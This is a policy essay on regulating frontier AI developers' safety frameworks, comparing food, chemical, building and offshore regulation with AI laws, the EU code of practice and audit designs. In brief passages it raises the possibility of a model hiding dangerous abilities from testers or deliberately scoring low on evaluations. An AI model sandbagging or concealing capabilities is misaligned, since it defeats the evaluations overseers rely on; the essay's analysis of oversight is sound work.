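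Rules that leave the details to companies therefore depend on checking, and the early record in food safety is poor. US inspectors visited fish processors once a year and checked a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so they could only read paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

Meat inspectors should have done better, since they were in the plants continuously. They could check whether a plant followed its plan (a compliance audit), but they lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good (an adequacy assessment). Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans would take up to five more years. Inspectors had these problems even though the science of contamination was far more settled than the science of AI risk.

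AI regulation has the advantage that a regulator could get to know each developer well, because there are so few. Even by the generous count, only twelve companies had published AI frameworks, while the federal chemical safety rule covers more than 25,000 facilities. British and Norwegian offshore regulators, who oversee fewer than 500 oil and gas facilities between them, employ specialists who can spend days on a platform or sit with an operator's control room staff. A state attorney general's office would have to hire such specialists or rely on auditors with those skills.

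### Julia Black on principles and trust

British financial regulators made the best-known attempt to replace detailed rules with broad standards, such as a duty to treat customers fairly. Unlike a management-based rule, such a principle describes good conduct without requiring a plan. Principles and management-based rules often appear together, and AI companies' frameworks contain many principles, such as a promise of "appropriate" security.

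*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black 2008), a study by a law professor at the London School of Economics, identifies seven ways principles-based regulation can produce the opposite of what its supporters expect. Five concern behavior and two concern language. A principle can make a rule's purpose clear to managers while leaving lawyers unsure what it means, and it can help or hinder communication between the regulator and companies.

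Companies are free to innovate, but if they don't know what an enforcer will accept, they may choose the most conventional option. An AI developer might copy a rival's framework because nobody has sued over it. Regulators have similar freedom and may also become cautious, particularly when politicians don't support tough enforcement. The system also gives more responsibility to a company's compliance staff, who can handle it only if they are already strong. Black cites research that found that compliance was the least developed part of financial institutions' internal systems. Most AI companies' frameworks don't include an executive risk officer, which suggests a similar weakness.

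In Black's sixth paradox, principles can encourage a company to think about what is right, but they also require it to decide which compliance risks deserve attention, and a habit of weighing those risks can crowd out the ethical thinking. The seventh and most serious paradox is that principles can build trust between companies and their regulator, but work only if a good deal of trust exists at the start. Companies must want to do more than the minimum, the regulator must communicate its goals clearly and enforce them predictably, and people must not rush to court.

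State AI laws are far from meeting these conditions. The British regulator had extensive enforcement powers of its own, so courts played little part, and it dealt with companies regularly. In Illinois, the attorney general enforces the act by suing. A developer that expects its next serious dealings with the state to be in court has good reason to put as little as possible in writing. Outside auditors might provide some of the regular contact, but the company will choose and pay them, which raises doubts about their independence.

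Detailed rules have many of the same problems as principles, and companies can exploit gaps in the details while obeying every word. Black recommended layering the two, with detailed rules under the principles where companies need them and principles over the rules to catch evasion. Even when the British regulator was most enthusiastic about principles, its handbook ran to several thousand pages. After the financial crisis, *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) reported that the principles-based approach had lost much of its reputation, although detailed rules had not done much better. The crisis therefore gives little support to either approach.

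### What fixed rules offer

Defenders of prescriptive rules say the rules provide certainty, equal treatment and easy enforcement. All three are real advantages, and equal treatment may be the most important for frontier AI.

Certainty matters most to companies with few staff. When US regulators extended management-based rules to local gas networks, hundreds of small utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to design a program and asked for instructions instead. Large pipeline companies preferred the freedom. Large AI developers can afford lawyers and engineers, so certainty benefits them less. Under fixed rules, a company also knows what it may ignore. If the law prescribes three defenses for model weights, a manager will find it harder to get money for a fourth.

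A fixed rule would bind Developers A and B equally, whereas self-written frameworks put the heavier legal duty on the more careful company. A fixed rule would also ease the worry about competitors that led Anthropic to abandon its commitment to pause. A company can more easily accept a burdensome safeguard if rivals covered by the law must adopt it too.

The objection to identical rules is that they can affect companies unequally. A safeguard might cost one company far more than another or suit only one company's technology. This objection is strong when the rules cover thousands of dissimilar food plants, but weaker when they cover a dozen AI developers that use similar hardware and methods.

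Fixed rules are easier to enforce because an inspector with a checklist can quickly confirm that a valve is there, or that two people approved each copy of a model's weights. The National Academies compare two regulators. The US offshore regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and with checklists they carry out over 20,000 inspections a year, often several in a day. Canada's energy regulator reported that a single audit of one operator's management systems could take nearly a year with its existing staff.

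That speed can mislead regulators, who may focus on what is easiest to check, a mistake the National Academies call the "streetlight effect." It is easy to check whether a company encrypts its model weights but hard to check whether a model can hide dangerous abilities from its testers, so a law built from the available checklists would cover encryption in detail and hidden abilities only briefly.

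### Starting with principles and adding rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat principles and rules as two ends of a scale and propose changing the mix over time. A requirement that AI systems be "safe and secure" is at the principles end. A requirement to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to shape the model, is at the rules end. The second requirement is easy to enforce but would tie companies to the method even after they had found a better one. Lawmakers can choose a different point on the scale for each safety practice and move it later.

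For the early years, they advise governments to require developers to follow high-level principles, with specific rules where practice is already settled. They also advise that regulators and third parties closely watch how companies apply the principles, and that governments urgently build their own expertise. As knowledge improves, more of the requirements should become specific rules.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list openly:

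- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

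If some of these are wrong, they say, a heavier reliance on rules might be preferable.

They assume that companies do not want what the public wants, and rely on close oversight to make up the difference. Their case therefore depends heavily on the sixth assumption, that regulators can judge whether a company's risk management is adequate. The American meat inspectors could not make this kind of judgment, while the British and Norwegian offshore regulators built workforces that could. The assumption is plausible only if governments also follow the advice to build expertise. Regulators know the least in the early years, when companies have the most freedom.

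Illinois follows only part of this plan. It requires third-party audits, but they check compliance, and it has no general principle that a developer's safeguards must be adequate. The federal FRONTIER Act comes closer because it includes a separate adequacy assessment.

Lawmakers or agencies also might not add the rules later. The US pipeline regulator made its management requirements more detailed after companies complained of ambiguity and some performed badly. British and Norwegian offshore regulators kept theirs general because they feared that detailed instructions would make operators feel less responsible for safety. An agency also needs the legal power to add rules. New York's new AI office can consider further requirements for reporting and publication, but that would not let it turn a proven safeguard into a binding rule.

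### What pollution planning laws achieved

The best statistical evidence on required planning comes from laws on toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 US states passed laws that made manufacturing plants review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic risk, but did not require any particular reduction. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants and compared changes at those under these laws with changes at plants elsewhere. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic releases that plants report.

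Plants under the planning laws reduced their total releases more than the others did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to use less of a chemical. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between plants, but states chose whether to pass the laws, and those that did may already have been moving toward cleaner production.

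Part of the apparent improvement may come from the way plants report. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. If the limit is 10,000 pounds, a plant that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 will report zero releases, although its use has barely changed. A research summary on the EPA's website, *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, estimates that this effect could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Because Bennear compared plants across states with the same federal register, the effect would distort that comparison only if the planning laws gave plants more reason to get under the limit. They might well have, since some applied only to heavy users of chemicals.

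The study establishes that a duty to plan can change what companies do even when the law requires no result. This matters for AI because it counts against the view that self-written plans are always just paperwork. But the size of the effect does not carry over to AI. Chemical releases happen every day, factories can count them, and reducing them often saves money. A modest average improvement is also detectable across 31,000 plants. There are only a dozen AI developers and no catastrophes to count, so statistics could not show whether a law had halved the risk or left it unchanged.

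### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand tried an outcome-based approach to buildings, with worse results. Its Building Act 1991 replaced detailed construction standards with a code that stated how a building must perform, for example by keeping out water. It came into force on January 1, 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the purpose was to make building more innovative and efficient. The act also let private certifiers, as well as local councils, approve building work.

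Many of the new houses leaked, and their frames rotted. The British trade magazine *Building* reported that up to 89,000 homes built between 1992 and 2002 were affected, a quarter of all new homes. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that the total liability was 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars. They also note that many people regard the case as an example of how not to write this kind of law.

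People disagree about how much of the damage the form of the rules caused. The NZ Herald attributes most of the early problems to untreated timber and to new wall claddings that were approved abroad but could not withstand New Zealand's rain. An article in the trade magazine Building Today argues that the code was sound and that builders broke it, because none of the leaky buildings complied with it.

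That defense is correct, but it leaves out how inspectors check compliance. A rule that a wall must keep out water is of little use to an inspector who cannot tell, on the day of the inspection, whether the wall will stay watertight for years. The National Academies attribute the failure to standards so vague that regulators had difficulty ensuring performance. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that local authorities lacked good ways to share what they learned, and that neither insurance nor lawsuits identified and priced the main causes of the leaks. Private certifiers had commercial reasons to be lenient, but councils had the same technical problem of judging whether a wall would last.

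In 2004, New Zealand adopted another regime instead of returning to the old system. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes this regime as still performance-based but more conservative. Lawmakers evidently thought that required outcomes could work with stronger controls.

The building case applies most closely to AI laws that set an adequacy standard. A law that required safeguards to be "adequate" would give assessors a harder version of the building inspector's problem, because they would have to predict how a safeguard will perform against attackers and models that do not exist yet. Both approaches also rely on the industry knowing its trade better than any official. The builders did, but that was not enough, because neither they nor the officials knew how the new materials would behave. Leaks were common enough that the country eventually found out and changed its law, but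 with AI, the first clear evidence that a safeguard was inadequate might be a catastrophic accident.

### Rare disasters in older industries

Oil platforms and pipelines are a closer comparison for catastrophic risk than factories or houses, but they provide less evidence. The National Academies committee found that claims about the merits of each kind of rule were too often anecdotal and that systematic research was lacking. It is hard to show that any rule has made a very rare event less frequent. It is even harder for a management-based rule, because many companies had some safety management before the law required it.

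The limited research available suggests that the benefits of required planning may fade. A new planning requirement can lead managers to notice problems they had ignored, but once they have fixed the easy ones, the planning can turn into paperwork. Offshore workers use the term "pencil-whipping" for thick documentation that has little connection to what people do. Bennear's results cannot rule out this decline for AI frameworks, which must stay useful through many generations of models.

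The other warning is that companies may count a drop in common harms as success even when the risk of a disaster hasn't fallen. An offshore operator can reduce falls, helicopter accidents and other ordinary injuries with little effect on the chance that the platform explodes, because explosions result from several failures interacting. An AI developer could likewise reduce harmful chatbot answers every year without reducing the risk that someone steals a dangerous model.

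As a partial remedy, the National Academies suggest that regulators and companies track near misses, which are more common than disasters and may have the same causes. The committee doubted that this data would predict disasters well enough to support binding targets, but thought it could show whether a safety program was having any effect. Illinois and New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents, and these reports could become a similar record. But they will be hard to compare, because each developer sets out in its own framework how it looks for incidents, and the company that looks hardest will probably report the most.

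## Setting a minimum without fixing the details

A minimum requirement is a legal lower limit on how good a company's framework must be. The Illinois act's ten topics hardly set one, because a company can cover all ten and commit itself to almost nothing. Suppose a legislature went further and required every developer to test whether new models can help with biological weapons, and to announce in advance which result would stop a release. Developer A could keep its 200 questions and its 60 percent threshold. Developer B could no longer merely promise to "consider appropriate testing." But a Developer C could still set a weak threshold, such as withholding a model only if it answers 99 percent of the questions correctly.

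Someone therefore needs the power to decide that 99 percent is too high. Legislators and advocates have proposed at least four ways to assign that power.

| Design | Who can find a framework inadequate? | When? | With what effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General legal standard: the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 | A court, if the attorney general sues | Once the company deploys a model | A penalty of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations, or a court order |
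| Agency rule: section 3 of the federal FRONTIER Act | A court, applying requirements written by a Commerce Department official | About a year after enactment at the earliest | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, or a court order |
| Code of practice: the EU's AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Any time after the company submits its framework | The company must show that it complies in some other way, or face a fine |
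| Standard that can rise but not fall: the 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation | A federal regulator | At scheduled examinations, or sooner for cause | Penalties, and a halt to development while a dispute lasts |

### A general standard in the first RAISE Act

The June 2025 text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), set a standard for both a developer's written protocol and its conduct. The protocol had to describe the testing procedure in detail, along with "reasonable protections and procedures" that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if carried out. The developer had to keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. It also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk.

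Developer B's promise to consider testing would have failed the first part because it describes no procedure. Developer C's 99 percent threshold would have been open to dispute. The attorney general could have requested the protocol, sued once the company deployed a model, and called experts to testify that a model answering 98 percent of the questions is already dangerous. Developer C would have called its own experts, and a judge would have had to choose between them.

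Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that this gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" over what counts as an unreasonable risk. That overstates the attorney general's legal power, because a court would have made the final decision. But most companies would rather settle than become the test case, so the attorney general's reading could have prevailed without a court endorsing it.

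The March 2026 amendments removed the standard. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. One topic is how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deployment, so the company itself judges what is adequate. The idea that developers should take "due care" remains only in the bill's opening statement of intent, and the penalty clause does not mention it.

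### Minimum requirements set by an agency

Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act would leave the content of the minimum requirements to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" and then review them at least once a year. The regulations would have to address every topic that the bill requires a framework to cover. The Under Secretary would issue them through notice and comment, the usual US procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone and then issues a final rule.

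If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the agency's requirements would be due by June 30, 2027, and the companies' first frameworks by January 1, 2028. Companies would have about six months to adapt. If the agency missed its deadline by more than that, companies would still have to publish frameworks but would have no minimum to meet.

The bill gives the Under Secretary very little guidance on how strict the minimum requirements should be. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it applies this standard to the adequacy assessments by independent verification organizations (IVOs), not to the minimum requirements. One Under Secretary could require companies to set a numerical threshold for every dangerous capability, and the next could require only a paragraph on each topic.

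The link between the requirements and the penalties is also weak. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, frameworks must conform to the section 3 minimum. But section 4 of the bill, which requires developers to publish a framework, doesn't mention that minimum, and its penalties apply to a developer that "violates this section." A company could argue that a framework covering every topic satisfies section 4 even if it falls below the minimum. A court might well reject that argument, since a minimum that binds nobody would be pointless, but Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence.

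The bill also doesn't assign anyone to compare every framework with the minimum. The yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework. IVOs would judge whether the framework is adequate, but only at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. For the other large developers, the comparison would be left to federal officials or state attorneys general, who would have no dedicated examiners.

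### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose models. The term is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws and includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The act doesn't explain in detail how to meet this duty, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code that does. They took nine months, according to a statement by the code's chairs, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety rules.

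A company may sign the code or show compliance in another way, but the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. If the Commission formally adopts the code, following it creates a legal presumption of compliance, according to a 2025 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars. The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

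The code's rules on frameworks are much more demanding than the American lists of topics. For each systemic risk, a signatory ordinarily has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one above what the model can already do. The framework has to describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will reach the next one. The company must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate a model. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

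The company still makes that finding itself. Developer C's 99 percent threshold would meet the requirement to be measurable, but Developer C would have to explain in writing why a model that answers 98 percent of questions about biological weapons poses an acceptable risk, and how much margin it has allowed in case the test is weak. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its adoption and can reject the explanation. Every 12 months, or sooner if something goes wrong, the company must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it.

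The code sets a minimum for security and leaves the means open. Every signatory must protect its models against a group at least as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The code lists security objectives and a default measure for each. One objective is to prevent unauthorized access to stored model weights, and the default is encryption with at least 256-bit security. A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective and the company explains how. Officials can check the default quickly, and a company with a better measure can use it without waiting for the code to be amended.

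### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

The code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to doing their own evaluations. Signatories must give these outsiders adequate access, information and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on simple benchmarks, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. This spares companies from repeating tests on a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. The exception should rarely apply to a new flagship model, which is normally more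 capable than the last.

The second exception applies if a company looks for qualified evaluators but appoints none. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company may go ahead without evaluators if it accounts for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is understandable while few organizations can do this work, but it also gives companies a reason to offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. The only safeguard is the AI Office's willingness to question the search.

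Even apart from the exceptions, the minimum is vague. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They report that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. A signatory can offer the same and call it appropriate until the AI Office disagrees.

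### A standard that can rise but not fall

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that criticized California's law for allowing empty frameworks, proposed an alternative in August 2026. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed schedule but could never lower them. It would draw on companies' published commitments, government analysis, independent research and earlier examinations. Congress would write five areas of risk into the statute, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the regulator could add to them but not remove any.

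Government examiners would check from the start whether each framework meets the standards. Private verifiers might later help check whether companies follow their frameworks, but only the government would ever judge whether the frameworks are adequate. If a company and an examiner disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. Of the four designs, this one gives the most power to the official who objects to Developer C's threshold, but it could also let a mistaken examiner stop a company's work for months.

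ARI's proposed ban on lowering standards would prevent retreats like those that xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made from their voluntary commitments. Once the regulator had made a commitment part of the minimum, a company could not go below it.

The ban would be hard to apply when tests change. Suppose the regulator requires companies to withhold any model that answers more than 60 percent of a set of biology questions correctly. Two years later, researchers show that the questions are a poor measure of danger and design a harder test. A limit of 50 percent on the new test might be stricter or looser than the old limit. ARI allows the regulator to relax technical standards as the science improves, so long as the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink. Nobody can yet measure that margin precisely, so the regulator would have to rely heavily on its own judgment, which companies would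 have grounds to dispute.

A rising standard also affects what companies reveal. ARI wants the requirements to become stricter in the next cycle when a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard. A company that invents an expensive safeguard would then have a reason to keep quiet about it, because using it openly might make it mandatory. But the requirement would also bind competitors, so a company that could meet it more cheaply than they could would have a reason to publicize the safeguard. Which motive is stronger probably depends on the safeguard.

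### Incorporating standards that barely exist

Legislators can also base a minimum on standards and practices developed outside the law. Illinois and New York require a company to describe in its framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. New York limits the best practices to "industry consensus" ones, and the FRONTIER Act refers to "widely-accepted" ones. If a mature standard for testing biological risks existed, this requirement would be substantial, because a company that ignored the standard would have to explain itself in public.

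Most areas of AI risk management have no established standard. Verfassungsblog described the effort to write standards for general-purpose models as still at an early stage in April 2025, and the EU's code of practice exists partly to fill the gap. A company could truthfully write that it reviewed the available standards and found none that addressed its main risks. In New York and Illinois, that would arguably satisfy the requirement, because the company only has to describe its approach, not reach a particular result. Security is an exception, since encryption and access control have long-established standards and the European code refers companies to a RAND report on protecting model weights.

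The word "consensus" also lets the slowest companies hold back the rest, because even a good practice is not a consensus practice if only two developers follow it. A company without an executive risk officer could say that it follows the industry, since most frameworks include no such role. The European code avoids this problem by requiring the "state of the art," which it defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond best practice. One leading company can raise that standard, but it is harder to enforce because a company and an official can easily disagree about where the forefront is.

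A company looking for material to incorporate can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. METR based it mainly on the European code, and also used common elements of companies' existing policies and California's SB 53. An American developer could adopt much of it and describe that as incorporating international practice. The European code could thus shape American frameworks without any American legislature adopting it, although a company that borrowed its wording would still have to choose its own thresholds.

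### Speed, certainty, influence and cost

A general standard needs no updating, since what is reasonable changes as knowledge does. But companies learn what it means only when courts decide cases, and with about a dozen developers there may be no decision for years. An agency can act sooner, though the FRONTIER Act would require a new round of notice and comment for each change, and its yearly review wouldn't oblige the Under Secretary to change anything. The European code's references to the state of the art also stay current without redrafting, but its listed measures do not. ARI's fixed cycle could be as slow as any other rulemaking, so ARI adds an emergency power to order a halt to a dangerous activity. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

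The order is roughly reversed for legal certainty. A company knows most about what it must do under a written agency rule, and least under a bare duty to be reasonable. Signatories to the European code get a detailed list of measures, though much of it depends on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate." The drafters had attached performance indicators to the measures, but the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them. Under ARI's plan, a company would know that the requirements will not loosen, but not how much stricter they will become.

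The industry can influence all four designs. A judge deciding what is reasonable will probably look at what other developers do. In notice and comment, the companies will usually be the best-informed commenters, and an agency with few experts of its own may struggle to check their claims. Participants in the European process could send written comments on each draft. The companies also had a less visible source of influence there, since the code was voluntary and would have failed if none of them signed it. ARI tries hardest to limit this influence. It distinguishes input from authorship and rejects "averaging industry custom." The minimum would take into account which safeguards have been proven feasible, but it could require more than those.

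Judging by SaferAI's scores, a regulator that based its minimum on typical company practice would set it about a third as high as one that used the best existing text for each criterion. Either way, every part of the minimum would come from text that some company had already written.

Thresholds exempt most smaller companies from these designs. The 2025 RAISE Act covered any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever its revenue. ARI would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and more than $1 billion in AI spending over three years, or about $330 million a year. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if training became much cheaper, Congress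 would have to act to keep the same models covered.

Vague duties are still hardest on the smaller covered companies. The European code lets small and medium-sized companies submit less detailed reports on their models and ask the AI Office for help, but they still need a full framework. The exception for similarly safe models may help them less than it appears to, because a company must know its reference model thoroughly, including its weights. A start-up could not normally use a rival's closed model as the reference, however similar the two were.

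### Whether the minimum becomes a ceiling

Critics of minimum requirements warn that companies will treat them as the most they need to do. Once a law defines what is good enough, a safety team that wants more has to explain why the company should exceed its legal duty. A code of practice may make this more likely, because a company gets the legal benefit by meeting the code and nothing extra for going beyond it.

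The concern is plausible, but its importance depends on companies' current standards. On SaferAI's scale, only Anthropic and OpenAI, at 34 and 33 percent, would have exceeded a minimum of 25 percent. If the critics are entirely right and both fell to 25, they would lose 17 points between them. Cohere alone, which scored 8 percent, would have to gain 17, and the other nine companies would have to rise as well. The loss could still matter more than the gain if the two leaders also build the most dangerous models, and a better-written framework does not necessarily make a company safer. But the leaders' higher standards were not secure without a law either, as Anthropic's 2026 rewrite showed.

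Drafters can also make it harder for companies to stop at an outdated minimum. ARI's standards would rise when a company shows that more is possible. The European code calls for the state of the art, and its preamble recommends that other companies consider adopting any alternative method that is at least as safe and more efficient. Neither approach gives a company much reason to be the first to do more.

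According to the sponsors' summary, section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. If the Under Secretary set a weak minimum, no state could add a stronger one on those subjects. ARI would let federal compliance satisfy a state requirement only where the federal rule is at least as protective, and would leave states free to demand more. Developers could then face several different minimums, which is the main practical argument for a single federal one.

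## What an audit checks

An outsider checking an AI company can ask whether it kept its promises, whether it is organized to keep them, whether the promises are good enough, and what one of its models can do. A company can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

### Four checks on two developers

Suppose Developer A tests a model with the 200 questions about biological weapons that it promised to use, and releases the model after it scores 55 percent, below the company's limit of 60. Developer B promised only to "consider appropriate testing." Its chief scientist considers a test, writes a two-line note saying the test would delay the launch, and releases the model untested.

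| Check | What it asks | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the company do what the law and its own framework require? | Passes | Passes |
| Review of internal controls | Do its roles, records and procedures make sure that it will? | Could fail | Could pass |
| Adequacy assessment | Are the framework and safeguards good enough to reduce the risk? | Uncertain | Fails |
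| Model evaluation | What can this model do? | Scores 55 percent | Scores 35 percent, though B does not know it |

B's note is enough to pass the compliance audit, even if the auditor thinks the reason in it is a bad one.

In a review of internal controls, the auditor would ask who at A can stop a release, and whether the test's graders report to the manager who wants to launch. A could do badly on these questions even though it ran this year's test properly. Good controls make a company follow its own rules. B's rule is easy to follow, so B could do well with a named official and a form to fill in before every launch.

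Company B fails the adequacy assessment because it released a model without knowing whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Company A might fail too. An assessor would ask whether the 200 questions measure real danger, why the company chose 60 percent rather than 40, and whether a model could deliberately score low.

The model evaluation ranks the two companies in the opposite order, because B's untested model happens to be less dangerous. B's next model might score 80 percent. An outside evaluator can confirm a developer's own result, for example by rerunning A's 200 questions and checking the grading. It can also try a different method, such as testing whether novices get further with the model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the first a confirmation assessment and the second a robustness assessment.

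Even a careful model evaluation can mislead people about the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four ways this happens:

- The evaluator tests the flagship model, but a version for internal use or a particular customer has fewer safeguards.
- The company later changes a filter or gives the model a new tool, and the old result no longer applies.
- Each part of a system is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together, as when software chains many harmless-looking steps into an attack.
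- The public product is secure, but the servers that hold the model weights are not, so a thief could take the model and run it without any of the safeguards.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They use "audit" to mean a check of both compliance and adequacy, which is much more than Illinois requires.

### The Illinois audit clause

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit of compliance with Section 10 of the act. A newly large developer has 90 days before the requirement applies to it. Besides the framework, the duties in Section 10 include reports to accompany new models, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes the ban seriously would have to compare what executives say in public with what the company does.

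This audit does not cover the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, because they are in other sections. The drafters may have intended it to cover incident reporting, though. A later section lets companies comply through an equivalent federal law, which must require audits, and the section describes those audits as covering incident reporting.

The auditor's report must include:

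- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, an explanation of each and the reason for it, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has put senior people in charge of implementation and given them the power to do it;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
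- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The list does not include an opinion on whether the framework is good enough. Even the recommendations concern policies and processes "for ensuring compliance." An auditor who thought B's framework worthless could say so, but B would have little reason to hire that auditor again.

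The act doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material." Suppose A releases twelve models in a year and tests eleven of them. One auditor might find substantial compliance because A kept its promise for eleven of the twelve. Another might find the opposite because the untested model was the most capable. The penalty clause has no such qualifier, so A could receive a favorable report and still face a lawsuit over the untested model. If the auditor judged the missed test immaterial, the report would not have to mention it, and the attorney general might never learn of it.

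The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a body of rules for auditing financial statements. No comparable rules exist for frontier AI. An auditor would probably borrow a general standard such as ISAE 3000, which accountants around the world use for audits of matters other than past financial results. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques auditors use under that standard. At Developer A, an auditor could inspect the test record, observe a test, interview the staff, ask an outside supplier of the test questions to confirm the details, and rerun the test. At Developer B, the auditor could read the note and interview the chief scientist.

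All these techniques help an auditor find out what happened. To judge whether it was acceptable, the auditor also needs audit criteria to compare the findings against. Illinois takes most of its criteria from the company's own framework, so even a perfect auditing standard would not help with a framework like B's.

### Turning a promise into something an auditor can check

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), is a guide to checking whether a company follows its safety framework. It was written for voluntary reviews, which Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission, but an Illinois auditor would face the same practical choices.

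The simplest method is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it. This is cheap and easy for outsiders to understand, but the grade for a vague commitment depends heavily on the grader.

An auditor can also work from a list of controls, meaning specific measures that are either in place or not. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, to stay accurate after release. The controls might include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of likely threats, and a meeting after each release. The auditor then tests a random selection.

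A third method grades how mature each process is, from one to five. For example, if a company has promised to forecast when models will become dangerous, level one means it does little or no forecasting, and level three means it forecasts consistently and uses the results in its decisions. The company complies if it reaches a target level set in advance, often level three.

An auditor could check even B's promise if B had a list of controls. B could require an official to list the possible tests before each release, give a written reason for rejecting any of them, and get a colleague's signature. The auditor could then catch a release that nobody had thought about. But the company, or a firm it hires, would normally write the controls, and B has the same reason to keep them vague as it had with its framework. Without written controls, the auditor has to rely on what employees remember considering.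 Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or expect to gain from a launch.

They also warn that a review of vague commitments can become a box-ticking exercise, and suggest asking reviewers to point out commitments that need more detail. An Illinois auditor could do this in its recommendations. This would take little effort and would show the public which parts of a framework nobody can check.

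For each practical choice, the paper offers three levels of ambition.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm and experts in each subject |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company is organized | Also documents on its procedures, and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
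| Method | Grade the framework as written | A light list of controls | A full list of controls |
| Publication | Only the fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to a failure | No delay to any release | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

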